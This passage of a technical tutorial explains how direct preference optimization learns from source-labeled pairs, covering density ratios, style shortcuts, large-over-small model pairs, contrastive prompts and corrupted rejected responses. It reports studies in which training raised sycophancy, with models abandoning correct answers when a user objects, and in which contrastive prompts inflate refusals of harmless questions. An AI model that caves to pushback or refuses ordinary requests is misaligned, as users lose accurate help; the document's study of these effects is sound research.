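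Real sources seldom share a base. The closest case may be a model before and after preference tuning, since the ideal tuned model is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β). But the tilt is then by the reward used in tuning, including its errors. When people write the chosen responses and a model writes the rejected ones, the two bases m+ and m− differ in all sorts of habits, and the learned reward becomes

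log(p+/p−) = (a − b)u + log(m+/m−) + constant.

Training rewards the extra term exactly as if people wanted it.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose people care only whether an answer is correct, not whether its style is ornate or plain. The chosen source is correct 90% of the time and ornate 80% of the time. The rejected source, which is also the reference model, is correct 60% of the time and ornate 10% of the time.

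| Answer | p+ | p− and π_ref | Ratio | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ornate | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.975 |
| Correct, plain | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| Wrong, ornate | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.018 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |

Being correct multiplies the density ratio by 6, and being ornate multiplies it by 36. Because 36 is 6 squared, the learned reward for ornateness is twice the reward for correctness. A wrong but ornate answer therefore outranks a correct but plain one, which is the opposite of what people want.

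Yet the trained model looks much better than the reference. With β = 0.5, its accuracy rises from 60% to 98%, because most of the probability goes to the answer that is both correct and ornate. The damage is visible only in the other answers. The reference model wrote the correct plain answer 13.5 times as often as the wrong ornate one, but after training the wrong ornate answer is 2.7 times as common as the correct plain one.

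The error is harder to see with β = 1, because the trained model then equals the chosen source and still writes the correct plain answer more often than the wrong ornate one (18% against 8%). Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO ranks responses by their probability relative to the reference model, not by raw probability. Checking which answers the model gives most often can therefore miss a wrong ranking.

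The ranking matters when correct ornate answers are rare. Suppose that on a harder question the reference model gives a correct plain answer 30% of the time, a wrong ornate one 10% of the time, a wrong plain one 60% of the time, and never a correct ornate one. If the learned reward is unchanged, accuracy rises from 30% to 38% with β = 2 and stays at 30% with β = 1. With β = 0.5 it falls to 8%, because 92% of the answers are wrong and ornate.

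Ornateness is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses but isn't what people care about. In real training, length and polish often play this part. The remedy in the example is to change the rejected source so that it is ornate as often as the chosen source, and to leave the reference model as it was. (How to produce such matched responses is a practical matter of prompting, sampling and editing.)

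| Answer | p+ | p−, style matched | Ratio | Optimum, β = 1 | p−, only totals matched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ornate | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.71 |
| Correct, plain | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, ornate | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With matched style, the ratio depends only on correctness. At β = 1, the trained model is correct 90% of the time and ornate 10% of the time, the same ornate rate as the reference model. Lowering β to 0.5 raises accuracy to 98% without changing the style. The unmatched rejected responses give the same accuracy, so measuring accuracy on questions like this one couldn't distinguish the two datasets. On the harder question, the matched reward gives 94% accuracy at β = 0.5, compared with 8% for the unmatched reward.

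Even when the totals match, the ratio depends on correctness alone only if the two sources have the same mix of styles among their correct answers, and also among their wrong answers. In the last two columns, the rejected source is again ornate 80% of the time and correct 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are nearly all ornate, while its correct answers are often plain. As a result, the wrong plain answer gets the same reward as the correct plain one.

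### Why the labels don't reveal the extra term

Someone who knows that people care only about correctness can see that the first dataset rewards the wrong thing, but no one could tell from the dataset alone. The same four ratios would result if people loved ornate answers and didn't mind errors, or if they liked both qualities and cared twice as much about style. For any utility u and any stretch factor, defining the extra term as whatever remains of log(p+/p−) makes the fit perfect.

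*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons that people did make. In its model, an annotator's choice depends on the difference in reward, how much attention the annotator pays to that difference, and a default leaning towards one of the options. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some choice of defaults reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. More labels of the same kind or a larger reward model can't resolve this ambiguity. Likewise, more pairs with source labels give a more precise estimate of log(p+/p−), but they don't help separate the part people want from the rest. Separating them requires information from outside the dataset, such as human judgments of some of the pairs or knowledge of how the two sources differ.

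### Qualities the sources share

Besides including differences that people don't care about, the learned reward leaves out any quality they do care about that both sources show equally often. Suppose both sources warn in 5% of their egg answers that a runny yolk is risky for people with weak immune systems. The density ratio for the warning is 1, so its learned reward is zero, however much people value it. The trained model keeps giving the warning about as often as the reference model does, unless warnings occur together with something that the ratio rewards.

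*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives another way to see this. The paper shows that the optimum also minimizes

KL(π ‖ p+) − KL(π ‖ p−) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Where the two sources agree, the first two terms cancel and only the pull towards the reference model remains. A developer who matches the sources on every feature except correctness therefore cannot use the same pairs to teach the model tone or safety.

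### Strength of preference

The learned reward can have the right sign for every feature and still have the wrong weights. For example, misspellings might appear in 1% of the chosen source's medical answers and half of the rejected source's, while dangerous doses appear in 1% and 4%. If the errors are independent, a misspelling divides the density ratio by 99, and a dangerous dose divides it by about 4. Training penalizes the misspelling far more heavily because it is better evidence of which source wrote the answer.

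Human comparisons have a milder form of this problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider one pair in which the worse answer has an obvious spelling error and another in which it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no method using only the direction of each preference can always find the model people would like best, because the directions don't show which prompts matter most. They also asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in over 25,000 pairs. Giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than making a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This comparison favors the first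 model, which was trained on the same kind of data as the test, but it suggests that the amounts contain information that the choices lack.

Response times may also contain some information about preference strength, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses this tendency by ranking each annotator's comparisons by speed and training the reward model to reproduce the ranking. In simulations, this matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. Source-labeled datasets have no response times.

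The overall scale of the learned reward is also uncertain. In the tilt condition, doubling u and halving a − b leaves the data unchanged, so a large learned reward can mean that people have a strong preference or only that the two sources are far apart. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for a version of DPO with an adjustable scale. In some datasets, different scales of the reward differences give exactly the same comparison scores.

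### Disagreement between people

In the egg example, the short answer is chosen in 12 out of 13 pairs that contain both answers, but this doesn't mean that 12 out of 13 people prefer it. The odds would be the same if everyone preferred the long answer.

Human labels are also ambiguous about disagreement, but less so than source labels. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that produce an even split. Every annotator may be choosing at random, half may always prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form forces them to pick. Anonymous forced choices identify only the average direction of preference. Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and allowing annotators to abstain shows how often they have no preference. Source labels don't identify even the average direction,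 and they involve no annotators who could be asked again.

Source labels handle variety better than pooled votes in one respect. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked it hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither liked. Similarly, a language model trained on choices from one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones mostly wrote sentences of medium length. But when the choices came from a single annotator who liked both lengths, the model learned to write both.

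Source labels resemble labels from the single annotator. If half of the people who write the chosen responses like short answers and half like long ones, p+ has two peaks. If the rejected source is spread evenly over all lengths, the density ratio has the same two peaks, so the learned reward doesn't favor medium-length answers as a compromise. Still, the model can't learn from these pairs which readers want which length, because the data would look the same if every writer liked a mix of short and long answers.

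### When no single utility exists

So far u has been a single number for each response, but human preferences may not fit one. Wills and colleagues give an exact test, which adds up the log-odds that people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If a single score explains the preferences, the sum is zero for every three responses. Circular preferences fail this test, but preferences with a clear order can fail it too. For example, if people prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each 73% of the time, the first two log-odds are 1 each. Under a single score, people would then prefer a to c with log-odds of 2, which is 88% of the time. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model can't remove this mismatch, because it lies in the preferences themselves.

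Pairs labeled by source always pass the test when their responses are drawn independently, so a close fit to such data is no evidence that any single scale can represent people's preferences, let alone that this one does.

### Recovering the labels and matching people

An experiment with constructed labels shows how far a learned reward can be from human preference. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) used language models to write 658 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair meant to express more of a trait, such as trust or patience, than the other. For each of 16 countries, they decided which response to label as chosen based only on whether the country's published average for that trait was negative. Mexico and Russia have negative averages on all six traits, so they got identical labels. The United States has no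 negative averages, so all its labels were the reverse of theirs. The researchers then used DPO to tune a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each country.

The models learned the labels well. Training widened the margin in favor of the chosen response in 94% of held-out pairs. On trust questions from the World Values Survey, which were written for people, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the countries' published trust averages. Their correlation with the answers people in those countries gave was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77, which includes both no agreement and strong agreement. The survey questions may be part of the difficulty, because people's answers also correlated only weakly with the published averages (0.39, with an interval that includes zero).

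With 16 hand-picked countries, the experiment can't establish that the models disagree with people. It does show that success on held-out pairs is very little evidence that they agree. Training widened the margin on 89% to 99% of held-out pairs, depending on the country, and it worked on both the American labels and the exactly opposite Mexican ones. This measure therefore shows how well a model has learned a labeling rule, regardless of which responses the rule favors. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues write that finite synthetic comparisons constrain the fitted margins on the texts they cover but "do not identify" a unique human utility function.

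## Choosing where rejected responses come from

A developer who has good chosen responses still has to choose the rejected ones, which determine the other distribution in the density ratio. The same answer about boiling an egg can teach a model to stay on topic, finish its sentences or get the cooking time right, depending on the rejected response it is paired with.

The default is to sample rejected responses from the model in training, as self-play fine-tuning does. The density ratio then rewards whatever the chosen source writes more often than the model does, so the pairs correct the model's actual habits. Developers also use weaker models, worse prompts, damaged copies of good answers and answers to other prompts. These sources can take less compute or give a clearer contrast, but each changes what the density ratio rewards.

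### A weaker model

In the simplest version, a large model and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and the developer labels the large model's answer as chosen. The rejected distribution p− is the small model's, so log(p+/p−) measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two responses. They hypothesize that a model can learn from this difference even if neither response is better than what it already writes.

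Geng and colleagues' main test starts from Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3. Tülu's developers collected responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000. They kept Tülu's fine-tuned 8B checkpoint and its 271,000 prompts but replaced the responses. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate the rejected ones, without judging the quality of either.

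| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected source) | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen source) | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead is best read as a tie, since it comes from the best of three small-model pairs. The other two pairs also helped. Taking chosen responses from Llama 3.2 3B and rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B gave 61.1. Doing the same with Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B gave 59.3, even though Qwen 1.5B scores 11.4 points below the model being trained. For the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9.

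The optimum formula explains how a model can outperform its teachers, because the gain depends on the difference in performance between them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3B solves 75.7% and Llama 1B solves 44.4%. These are odds of 3.1 and 0.8, so being correct multiplies the density ratio by about 3.9. The Tülu checkpoint solves 76.0%. If correctness were all that mattered and every problem were equally hard, the optimum at β = 1 would multiply its odds by 3.9 and raise its accuracy to 92%. In the experiment, it reached 81.5%. Training stops well short of the optimum, and a network can't become more accurate by reweighting answers it is unable to produce.

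A second experiment rules out the possibility that the model improves by copying a better one. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, labeled its answers as chosen and paired them with rejected answers from Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, although one of the eight scores fell. Fine-tuning on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Here p+ comes from the reference model, so the formula gives π_ref multiplied by (π_ref/p−)^(1/β), which moves the model further away from Llama 3.2 3B. The gain is small. Both models decoded greedily, always taking the most likely next token, so each produced only one answer per prompt. Strictly speaking, the density ratio is then infinite or zero for the texts in the dataset, and any useful ratio comes from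 the network generalizing across prompts.

### Three bold sections instead of two

The same mechanism can overshoot badly. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses they had built with a fixed number of sections under bold headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
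| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

After training to prefer responses with three sections over responses with two, the model put a heading on nearly every word, though no response in the training data looked like that. The density ratio is infinite at three sections, zero at two, and undefined for any other number because the data contain no such responses. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and the natural extrapolation from "three beats two" is that more sections are better.

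A small reward per section can raise the average number of sections from 5.9 to 81.1. Suppose the learned reward rises by a fixed amount w with each extra section, and the number of sections in the reference model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with mean 5.9. Multiplying this distribution by exp(w/β) for every section gives another Poisson distribution with mean 5.9 · exp(w/β). This mean reaches 81.1 when w/β is 2.6. With β = 0.1, w is only 0.26, at which the classifier gives the three-section response a 57% chance of being the chosen one. Training can push w higher still, because the three-section response is chosen in every pair and a larger w always lowers the loss.

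So the gain on benchmarks and the 81 sections have the same cause. In both cases the model moves in the direction from the rejected source to the chosen one and doesn't stop at the chosen source. For correctness this is welcome, since an answer can't be more than correct. A count of headings has no such ceiling. (DPO isn't solely to blame for overshooting: plain fine-tuning on responses with nine sections led to 24.6.)

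### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

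Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than it was before training. The probabilities of both responses fell during these runs, and the researchers suspect that this does most harm when both responses are better than anything the model writes. Another factor may be that when two models are nearly equal in quality, only a small part of the log density ratio, log(p+/p−), reflects quality, so other differences between the models make up most of the reward.

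Their theoretical analysis has a similar condition. They replace the language model with a linear classifier and measure each classifier's skill by its cosine similarity α to the perfect one. The student has α₀ and the teachers have α_c and α_r. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s,

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With α₀ = 0.8, α_c = 0.6 and α_r = 0.4, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 63%, and training can still help as long as s is below 0.09. In a space of many dimensions, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so s is usually close to zero. The proof also requires training to stop in time, before the student picks up the teachers' errors. Language models trained on similar data may well have errors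 that overlap more than random ones do.

### Large-over-small pairs in released models

At least two families of open models use this recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how developers at the Allen Institute for AI applied it to their reasoning model. They took 200,000 prompts and had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with their reasoning visible. They say they used a single pair of models because few open models show their reasoning, so they couldn't assemble a varied pool for a judge to choose from. In a test on a 7B development model, DPO on these pairs raised the benchmark average from 70.3 to 72.9, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5. Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so training a model to imitate a stronger model's responses can make it worse, even when pairing those responses with rejected ones improves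 it.

The developers removed chosen responses that mention other companies' models, among other things, but did not filter the rejected responses. Such mentions can therefore appear only in rejected responses, so by the density-ratio formula, training should make the model less likely to produce them.

For the version that answers without visible reasoning, they compared several kinds of preference data:

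| Preference data | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer, stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, unjudged | 57.6 |
| Unjudged and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

A better judge and better generators gave no improvement on their own. The developers suspect that the responses had all become too good to differ usefully. Judged pairs did about as well as unjudged ones only after the developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Combining judged and unjudged pairs did clearly better than using either kind alone.

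Large models write longer answers, and the report notes that in a fifth of the unjudged pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The judged pairs had almost as large an imbalance. For conversational prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks somewhat at first, but the model trained on these pairs was better after the later reinforcement learning stage.

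The other family is SmolLM3, a 3B model that Hugging Face introduced in *SmolLM3* (2025). RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of lecture slides, describes its preference data as similar to Olmo 3's. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a third-party summary, names the same two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024).

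### What else separates a large model from a small one

A fixed pair of models differs in the same ways on every prompt, and only some of those differences concern quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a short formula. Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones. Someone who sees only whether each response has the feature, and guesses when both or neither do, can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

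½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

With 70% and 30%, this is 70%. More data doesn't reduce it, because every pair has the same two authors.

In their experiments, formatting alone was sometimes a perfect shortcut for telling chosen from rejected responses. They trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, excluding length. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, it ranked the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Length was also a useful clue in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response was longer in 81 to 87% of cases. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the chosen response was longer slightly less than half the time, yet training on those pairs still gave poor results.

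Taking chosen responses from a large model and rejected ones from a small model can work surprisingly poorly. Curci and colleagues took the prompts of a judged OLMo 2 dataset and regenerated the responses this way. OLMo 2 1B gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.1 points on the regenerated data, averaged over several model pairs. Six other models all improved with the judged data. When the chosen responses came from Qwen3 4B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, three of the six got worse and the rest stayed level or gained much less. Yet the models learned the labels of the data from a single model pair far more accurately than those of the judged data.

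This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Geng and colleagues also trained an OLMo 2 model, the 7B, and their unjudged pairs did as well as its official preference data (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different generators and mostly different students, and neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy. Curci and colleagues tested one explanation by drawing responses from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and pairing responses from different tiers, still without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another. A third student improved slightly and a fourth didn't, and all four remained well below the results with judged data. A varied pool therefore weakens the shortcut but doesn't replace the judge. For someone starting out, the mixed dataset from *Olmo 3* looks like the safer example to follow.

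The accuracy formula can understate the effect of rare features, which can be the ones that change most in training. If a feature appears in 1% of chosen responses and 0.01% of rejected ones, it identifies the chosen response with only 50.5% accuracy. But its density ratio is 100, so in the ideal case the model learns a large reward for it.

Sycophancy may be such a trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often models switch to a wrong answer when a user objects to a correct one, with "Are you sure?" or something more forceful. On 1,000 factual questions that it first answered correctly, Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B gave 35%, and reversing the labels on those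 pairs gave 0.6%.

The researchers trained 15 models on different pairs of teachers and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They chose this ratio because it approximates the density ratio of the two teachers. Qwen3 32B's sycophancy rate is 22.5 times that of Qwen3 0.6B, which makes it a poor choice for limiting sycophancy.

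That argument needs an extra step, because the density ratio applies to one prompt at a time and the training data contain almost no prompts of this type. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in 11 of them, and the chosen response never gives in to the user. The chosen responses don't agree with users more often in general, either. The student must therefore have learned something broader, like "write more like the large model and less like the small one", and applied it to situations it never saw in training. Reading the pairs isn't enough to catch unwanted traits, since a trait can pass to the student without appearing in a single example. It makes sense for developers to measure those traits in the two generators before using them.

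### One model under two prompts

A developer can also produce both responses with the same model and change only the instructions. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) does this to train models on principles written in plain language. For harmlessness, one prompt asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful response, and the output of the first is always the chosen one. Methods such as Constitutional AI instead sample two responses to the same prompt and have a model judge which one follows the principle better.

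When a model M generates chosen responses from a good instruction c+ and rejected responses from a bad instruction c−, the two distributions are p+(y|x) = M(y|x, c+) and p−(y|x) = M(y|x, c−). If M is equally likely to receive either instruction, the density ratio p+(y|x)/p−(y|x) gives the odds that response y came from the good one. The learned reward therefore measures how strongly a response indicates that M received the good instruction.

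A response can signal that it came from the harmless prompt without being any better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M refuses to answer a question about boiling eggs 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 0.1% of the time when told to be harmful. Few pairs in the dataset contain a refusal, but refusals are 10 times as likely under the harmless prompt. If the reference model refuses 0.5% of the time, the optimal model refuses about 5% of the time at β = 1 and about a third of the time at β = 0.5.

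Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The good prompt should be more likely than the bad one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the outputs differ little in other respects. They found that working on the second rule was often more worthwhile than working on the first. Their harmlessness prompts often differed only in a short description in parentheses before the assistant's turn. The second rule has the same aim as matching the style of two sources, but matching is easier here because one model writes both responses.

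They trained a separate reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which in the ideal case has the same optimum as DPO. When LLaMA 7B generated the data, human raters preferred the resulting model to one trained on LLaMA's own judgments. It scored 5.6 for harmlessness and 5.9 for helpfulness, on a scale where the two models' scores add up to 9 and 4.5 is a tie. With LLaMA 30B as the generator, its scores fell to 4.7 and 4.5.

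The reward models agreed with people much less than these results suggest. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the one trained on data from LLaMA 7B picked the preferred response 64% of the time for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, compared with 50% for guessing. With data from the 30B model, the figures were 67% and 56%. A reward model can evidently help improve a language model even when it is unreliable at ranking two given answers.

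The "good" prompt sometimes yields the worse answer, as *CantoneseLLM v2* found with its instruction to be extremely detailed. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises the same objection to RLCD and adds a step in which the model scores its own responses, again with a pair of contrasting prompts. Whether rescoring helps depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues tried relabeling their pairs with the generating model. At 7B, the results were much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the version with source labels in 76 to 89% of comparisons. The small model was apparently more reliable at writing a bad answer on request than at recognizing one. At 30B, relabeling won on story outlines and narrowly on helpfulness, and lost narrowly on harmlessness.

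With this source, unlike most of the others, the developer can compute log(p+/p−) for any text before training, because they have M and both prompts and can add up the token log probabilities under each. They can then check whether the reward they are about to teach ranks a few hundred answers in the same order as people did. The same check works for a large and a small model if their probabilities are available and the sampling settings don't change them.

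### Damaged copies of a good answer

Corrupting the chosen response is the option that takes the least compute. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of producing rejected responses without human labels, two of which corrupt the human-written response. Its loss is the ranking form of NCE with DPO's implicit reward as the score, and it compares one human-written response with up to 11 synthetic ones.

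The first replaces 15% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model draws each new token from its own distribution, given the text before it. Because the rejected response is an edit of the chosen one, the simple ratio p+/p− doesn't apply, but the odds for a single replaced token are easy to work out. Call the original token a and the replacement b. The odds that the text with a is the original are

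[p+(a)/π(a)] / [p+(b)/π(b)] × p+(rest | a)/p+(rest | b),

where π is the model that made the edit, "rest" is the text after the token, and all the probabilities depend on the text before it.

The first factor rewards tokens that people use more often than the model does at that point. If people begin the egg answer with "Six" more often than the model does, and with "Ten" less often, this factor favors "Six". The second factor rewards tokens that fit what comes after them. If we change "cold" to "hot" in the answer "Six minutes, then into cold water to stop the cooking", the sentence still reads well up to "hot water", but "to stop the cooking" no longer makes sense. A language model rarely makes this mistake, because it picks each word to fit the words before it. Much of the training signal may therefore go into avoiding texts that the model would rarely write.

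The second method cuts the response at a random point and marks it as finished. A cut can turn the long text into the short one but never the reverse, so the odds in favor of the longer text are infinite, however often people give the short answer by itself. "Six minutes" is always rejected in favor of "Six minutes, then into cold water to stop the cooking", although many cooks would be happy with the shorter answer. These pairs train the model to keep writing, which is useful if it stops in the middle of a sentence and harmful if its responses are already too long.

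Having another model write a worse version of the answer gives more control. As a baseline for DPO, Feng and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each question with its good answer and asked for an unhelpful one. For a question about when Virgin Australia started operating, it wrote that the airline "definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places". The density ratio is then higher for facts than for evasions, but it is also higher for the human writers' phrasing than for GPT-3.5's.

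The researchers trained OpenLlama 3B and had GPT-3.5 compare its answers with the human-written ones:

| Training after initial fine-tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| More imitation, 200 steps | 50.5% |
| More imitation, 1,000 steps | 52.2% |
| DPO against GPT-3.5's unhelpful answers | 55.5% |
| Own samples as rejected responses, 200 steps | 56.0% |
| Mixture of replaced tokens, cuts and answers to other prompts, 1,000 steps | 57.6% |
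| The same mixture, ranked | 60.8% |
| Own samples, ranked, 200 steps | 64.3% |

"Ranked" means that the loss also orders the rejected responses by how closely their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) resemble the human-written answer. Ranking made more difference than the choice of source. It adds information that source labels don't contain, so the results in the last two rows don't depend on the density ratio alone. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, GPT-3.5's unhelpful answers led to a win rate of 38.3%, well below the 47.1% for imitation. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal in irrelevant answers, but the number of rejected responses per prompt also differed in their comparison, at one versus 11.

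The corruptions did less damage here than the swapped tokens that cut a Llama model's win rate to 1% in the experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues set β to 5, so a flawed reward changes the model much less than it would with β = 0.1.

### Answers to other prompts

The last source needs no generation at all. Feng and colleagues take the other responses in the same training batch and use them as rejected responses, so an answer about tax law may appear under the egg question. If p(y) is the frequency of a response over the whole dataset, then p− = p(y) and the learned reward is

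log [p+(y|x) / p(y)],

which statisticians call the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response. It measures how much likelier the response becomes once one knows the prompt, and so it rewards relevance.

Any decent language model already keeps to the subject, and training makes responses more relevant than the reference model's. Suppose people answer the egg question with "Six minutes in boiling water" 3% of the time and with "It depends on how you like it" equally often. The first response makes up 0.01% of the whole dataset and the second 1%, so they are 300 times and 3 times as common among answers to this question as in the dataset. If the reference model assigns both the same probability, the trained model makes the specific answer 100 times as likely as the vague one with β = 1, and 2.5 times as likely with β = 5. This may usefully reduce evasive answers, but it also penalizes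 phrases that are common for good reason, such as "I don't know".

The model can't learn the difference between a right and a wrong answer to the same question from these rejected responses. "Twenty minutes in boiling water" is almost as rare under other prompts as "Six minutes in boiling water", so p(y) doesn't separate them. Any preference for the correct time comes from p+ alone, and the model has to infer it from pairs in which the rejected response is about an unrelated topic, such as tax.

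Feng and colleagues used only answers to other prompts as rejected responses when they trained a contrastive model to continue Wikipedia articles from the first 15% of the text. Its win rate against the real continuations was 45.5%, compared with 50.8% for a model trained by imitation. The win rate rose to 53.8% only when they averaged the two models' weights, with 90% from the imitation model. Even without averaging, the contrastive model did better than the imitation model on a measure of how closely the generated texts as a whole resemble human ones (0.61 against 0.52). The researchers attribute the weak win rate to noise, since a short opening allows many continuations.

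| Source of rejected responses | What the reward measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | What the chosen source writes more often than the model does | The model copies the chosen writers' quirks along with their strengths |
| A weaker model | How much likelier the stronger model is to write the text | Length, formatting and hidden traits such as sycophancy grow along with ability |
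| The same model under a contrary prompt | How strongly the text signals the good prompt | The model exaggerates the signals, for example by refusing too often |
| Replaced tokens | Human word choice, and fit with the text that follows | Training targets mistakes that the model rarely makes |
| Cut-off answers | Continuing instead of stopping | Answers become too long |
| Answers spoiled by another model | Absence of the requested flaw and of the editor's phrasing | The model learns to recognize the editor |
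| Answers to other prompts | Relevance to the prompt | Right and wrong answers to the same question get similar rewards |

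## Choosing how closely rejected responses resemble chosen ones

Most sources of rejected responses can produce ones that closely resemble the chosen response or look nothing like it, and a developer who samples several candidates per prompt can decide which to keep. If the chosen response is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water," the rejected one could be the same sentence with "sixteen" in place of "six," or a string of random characters.

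Many developers prefer hard rejected responses, which the current model scores about as high as the chosen ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that picking them raised win rates on open-ended instructions. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models learned to program better from the mistakes of much smaller models than from their own. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "close" refers to the current model's scores in the first study and to which model wrote the rejected response in the second.

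### Why overlap helps a classifier

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the weight in the DPO gradient as emphasizing pairs whose margin is still too small, which is one argument for hard rejected responses. Once the chosen response leads by 5 in implicit reward, a pair has less than 1% of the maximum weight. This argument applies only after training has made the margins differ between pairs, because every implicit reward starts at zero and every pair starts with the same weight.

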